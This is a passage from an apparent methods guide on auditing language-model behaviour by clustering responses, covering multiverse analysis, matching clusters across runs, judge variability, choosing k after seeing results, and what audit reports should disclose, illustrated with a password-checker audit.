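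Saban presents this as one of three clusters and supports the number with the silhouette score, which was 0.71 for three clusters, 0.46 for two and 0.62 for four. But the software grouped only nine items, one for each combination of three attacks and three models. The gap between the judge and the sandbox is obvious from the counts and does not depend on the clustering.

### Running every reasonable analysis

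An auditor can find out how much a claim depends on the settings by trying every reasonable combination. This is called multiverse analysis, and Steegen et al. (2016) introduced it in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*. They re-examined two studies of whether fertility affects religious and political views differently in single women than in other women. Preparing the data involved several arbitrary choices, such as which days of the menstrual cycle count as fertile and whether a woman who is dating counts as single.

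For the first study, Steegen et al. found 120 reasonable combinations of these choices. The original researchers had used one of them and reported a significant effect on religiosity (p = 0.012), but only 7 of the 120 gave a significant result. A grid of all the p-values also showed which choices affected the result. For social attitudes in the second study, the effect was usually significant if women who were dating counted as single and not significant if they counted as in a relationship.

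An auditor could apply the same idea to clusters:

1. Write down the claims to test, such as "poor programs form their own cluster".
2. List the reasonable options for the representation, any UMAP step, the clustering method and k.
3. Remove combinations that make no sense or that answer a different question.
4. Run all the others.
5. Match the clusters between runs.
6. For each claim, record which runs support it and what those runs have in common.

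The third step takes the most judgement. Short, Breznau and colleagues (2026) distinguish defensible options from equivalent ones in *Multicurious*, a guide to multiverse analysis. An option is defensible if a researcher could justify using it alone. Two options are equivalent only if they are interchangeable for the question at hand. An embedding that groups responses by topic and a list of features that groups them by behaviour may both be defensible, but they suit different questions, so mixing them would make the results look less stable than they are.

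*Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) applies multiverse analysis to text classified by software. It analyses two statistical models separately because they estimate different quantities. Most of the variation in its results came from the choice of classification algorithm, and other decisions mattered relatively little. In an audit, the choice of representation could similarly affect the findings more than the number of clusters, k.

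### Matching clusters between runs

When two runs have different numbers of clusters, a Jaccard score alone is hard to interpret because it falls whether a cluster splits or merges. The auditor can tell the two cases apart by calculating what percentage of the old cluster is in the new one and what percentage of the new cluster came from the old one.

| Cluster at k = 3 | Best match | Share of old cluster in the match | Share of match from old cluster | What happened |
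|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor programs | all programs, k = 2 | 100% | 14% | merged |
| Sound programs | one style, k = 5 | 33% | 100% | split |
| Refusals | refusals, k = 5 | 100% | 100% | unchanged |

If both percentages are low, the old cluster has broken up and its members have joined others.

Suppose the auditor runs the password audit with two representations. The first uses only the text and can't separate poor programs from sound ones, so extra clusters first divide the refusals by tone and then the programs by style. The second adds the results of running each program on a list of weak passwords.

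| Claim | Text only: k = 2, 3, 5 | With test results: k = 2, 3, 5 |
|---|---|---|
| refusals never share a cluster with programs | yes, yes, yes | yes, yes, yes |
| one cluster contains all the refusals | yes, no, no | yes, yes, yes |
| poor programs have their own cluster | no, no, no | no, yes, yes |
| refusals are the largest cluster | no, no, no | no, no, yes |

The poor programs are real, but they have their own cluster in only two of six runs. The cluster appears whenever the representation includes the test results and k is at least 3. The auditor learns more from this pattern than from the number of runs that contain the cluster. *IPMAN* (2026), a paper on displaying multiverse results, similarly objects to drawing conclusions by counting significant estimates and favours examining which combinations of choices produce which results.

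Short and colleagues also warn that a result isn't more likely to be true because it occurs in more runs. If the auditor added runs with the test results at k = 4, 6 and 7, the poor programs would probably have their own cluster in five of nine runs instead of two of six, even though the auditor would have learned nothing new. Similar runs can also make a finding look robust because they repeat nearly the same analysis.

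Better measurement can reduce the number of analyses in a multiverse. Steegen et al. recommend it when results depend on one arbitrary choice, and suggest rewording the ambiguous survey question about dating. An auditor can similarly improve measurement by running the programs. Once the test results are available, there is no good reason to study program quality from the text alone, so analyses that use only the text can be dropped from that question.

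### Separating the effect of a setting from chance

If a language model groups or judges the responses, some changes between runs will have nothing to do with the settings. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts, then repeated the comparison with identical instructions and the setting that should make its output least random. The overall score moved by about one point, but 21.2% of the prompts switched between a win, a loss and a tie. Between the first two runs, 56 prompts moved towards one model and 49 towards the other, so the changes mostly cancelled out.

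Two runs might both put 10% of responses in "poor programs" without putting the same responses there. Because matching prevalence can hide this difference, the auditor should compare the members of each cluster as well as its size.

Yorke also measured how much of each change came from the instructions. When the judge was told to put accuracy first, 26.9% of results differed from those under the original instructions. Repeating the two sets of instructions unchanged altered 21.2% and 19.3% of results, an average of about 20.2%, so the new instructions accounted for only about 6.7 percentage points. An auditor can make the same correction by running each setting twice and subtracting the average disagreement between repeats. Every setting needs its own repeat because this disagreement ranged from 2.0% to 21.2% in Yorke's experiment.

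### What a multiverse costs

Each choice multiplies the number of runs. Three representations, two options for UMAP, two clustering methods and seven values of k make 84 runs. *Approximation and Progressive Display of Multiverse Analyses* (2023) puts the median size of multiverse analyses used in practice in the thousands.

Clustering 300 embeddings 84 times takes little compute compared with running the language models. If k runs from 2 to 8, the 84 runs produce 420 clusters, and naming all of them would be wasteful. The auditor can first match clusters by their members, then name only those that matter to a claim. If even the clustering takes too much compute, Short and colleagues suggest running a sample of the combinations and reporting how it was chosen.

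More runs aren't always better. *Agentic Path Maps* (2026), a study of how people review analyses by AI agents, notes that too many alternatives, or poorly justified ones, can hide meaningful effects. For example, an auditor who includes k = 2 for a model with a dozen obvious behaviours will find that almost every claim fails in at least one run.

### Choosing k after seeing the results

An auditor who tries many groupings and reports only the best will usually exaggerate how good it is. Ullmann, Peschel and colleagues (2023), in *Over-optimism in unsupervised microbiome analysis*, measured this with data on people's gut bacteria. They tried 31 combinations of methods on one sample, then applied the combination with the highest silhouette to a separate sample from the same collection. Over 50 repetitions, the silhouette fell by an average of 20% with samples of 100 people and 7% with samples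 of 3,500. The drop tended to be smaller when they tried only five combinations.

The auditor's preferences can also influence the number chosen. An auditor who wants the password model to look safe could choose two clusters and leave out the poor programs, while one who wants to show that it is unhelpful could choose five and report that refusal is its most common behaviour. The standard rules often disagree, so either auditor might find one that supports their choice.

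AI agents make this kind of selection easier. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) had agents run about 5,000 analyses of three datasets, each with a fixed hypothesis. They told some agents that the hypothesis was implausible and encouraged others to search for support. The share of analyses supporting the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between these extremes. An AI auditor screened out invalid analyses, but the instructions still affected the results of those that passed. Bertran and colleagues therefore want researchers to publish their prompts along with their code and data.

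Preregistration, in which researchers publish their plan before seeing the results, makes such selection harder. An auditor usually can't name the right k in advance but can commit to a rule for choosing it, including the range to search, the formula and how to break ties. Steegen et al. point out that an arbitrary choice is still arbitrary even if a researcher makes it early. Short and colleagues therefore recommend preregistering the whole multiverse, so that nobody can quietly drop unfavourable runs.

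Auditors may be unable to make a full plan when they are looking for behaviours nobody has foreseen. Ullmann and colleagues advise researchers in this position to say that the work is exploratory, disclose that they tried several methods, and check the result on separate data, which for an auditor means held-out responses.

### What an audit report should disclose

*One Tool, One Taste?* is a good example of how to report the number of clusters. Its main analysis divides 73 web pages into six types, with nine pages left over. It also reports that 60 combinations of UMAP and HDBSCAN settings gave between 3 and 12 types, with a median of 7. It explains that it excluded a minimum cluster size of two because two similar pages are a pair, not a type. It uses the six types only as a description and bases its numerical claims on statistics that don't involve clusters.

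An audit of a language model should disclose:

- the prompts, the number of responses to each, and the audited model's settings;
- the representation, including any UMAP step and how the auditor filled missing data;
- the clustering method, every granularity setting, the random seeds and the software versions;
- any instruction to a language model about how many groups to make or how detailed they should be;
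- the range of k searched, which can change the result, as it did for Dong and colleagues;
- the rule for choosing k, and whether the auditor chose it before or after seeing the clusters;
- whether the auditor tested for a single cluster, which *Entia Non Sunt Multiplicanda* recommends that journal editors ask;
- the share of responses left out as noise;
- which version of the clusters each figure describes, if there was more than one;
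- how often the judge changed its verdicts when the auditor repeated the same setup;
- for each main claim, the settings under which it held and those under which it failed.

Where privacy and safety allow, the auditor should also publish the responses with their cluster labels, so that others can regroup them.

In the password audit, the model refused 90 of 300 requests and delivered 30 programs that missed most weak passwords in a direct test. These programs formed their own cluster at k = 3 and k = 5 when the representation included the test results, but never when it used only the text. The auditor chose k = 3 after seeing the results and did not rank the behaviours, because their order changes with k.
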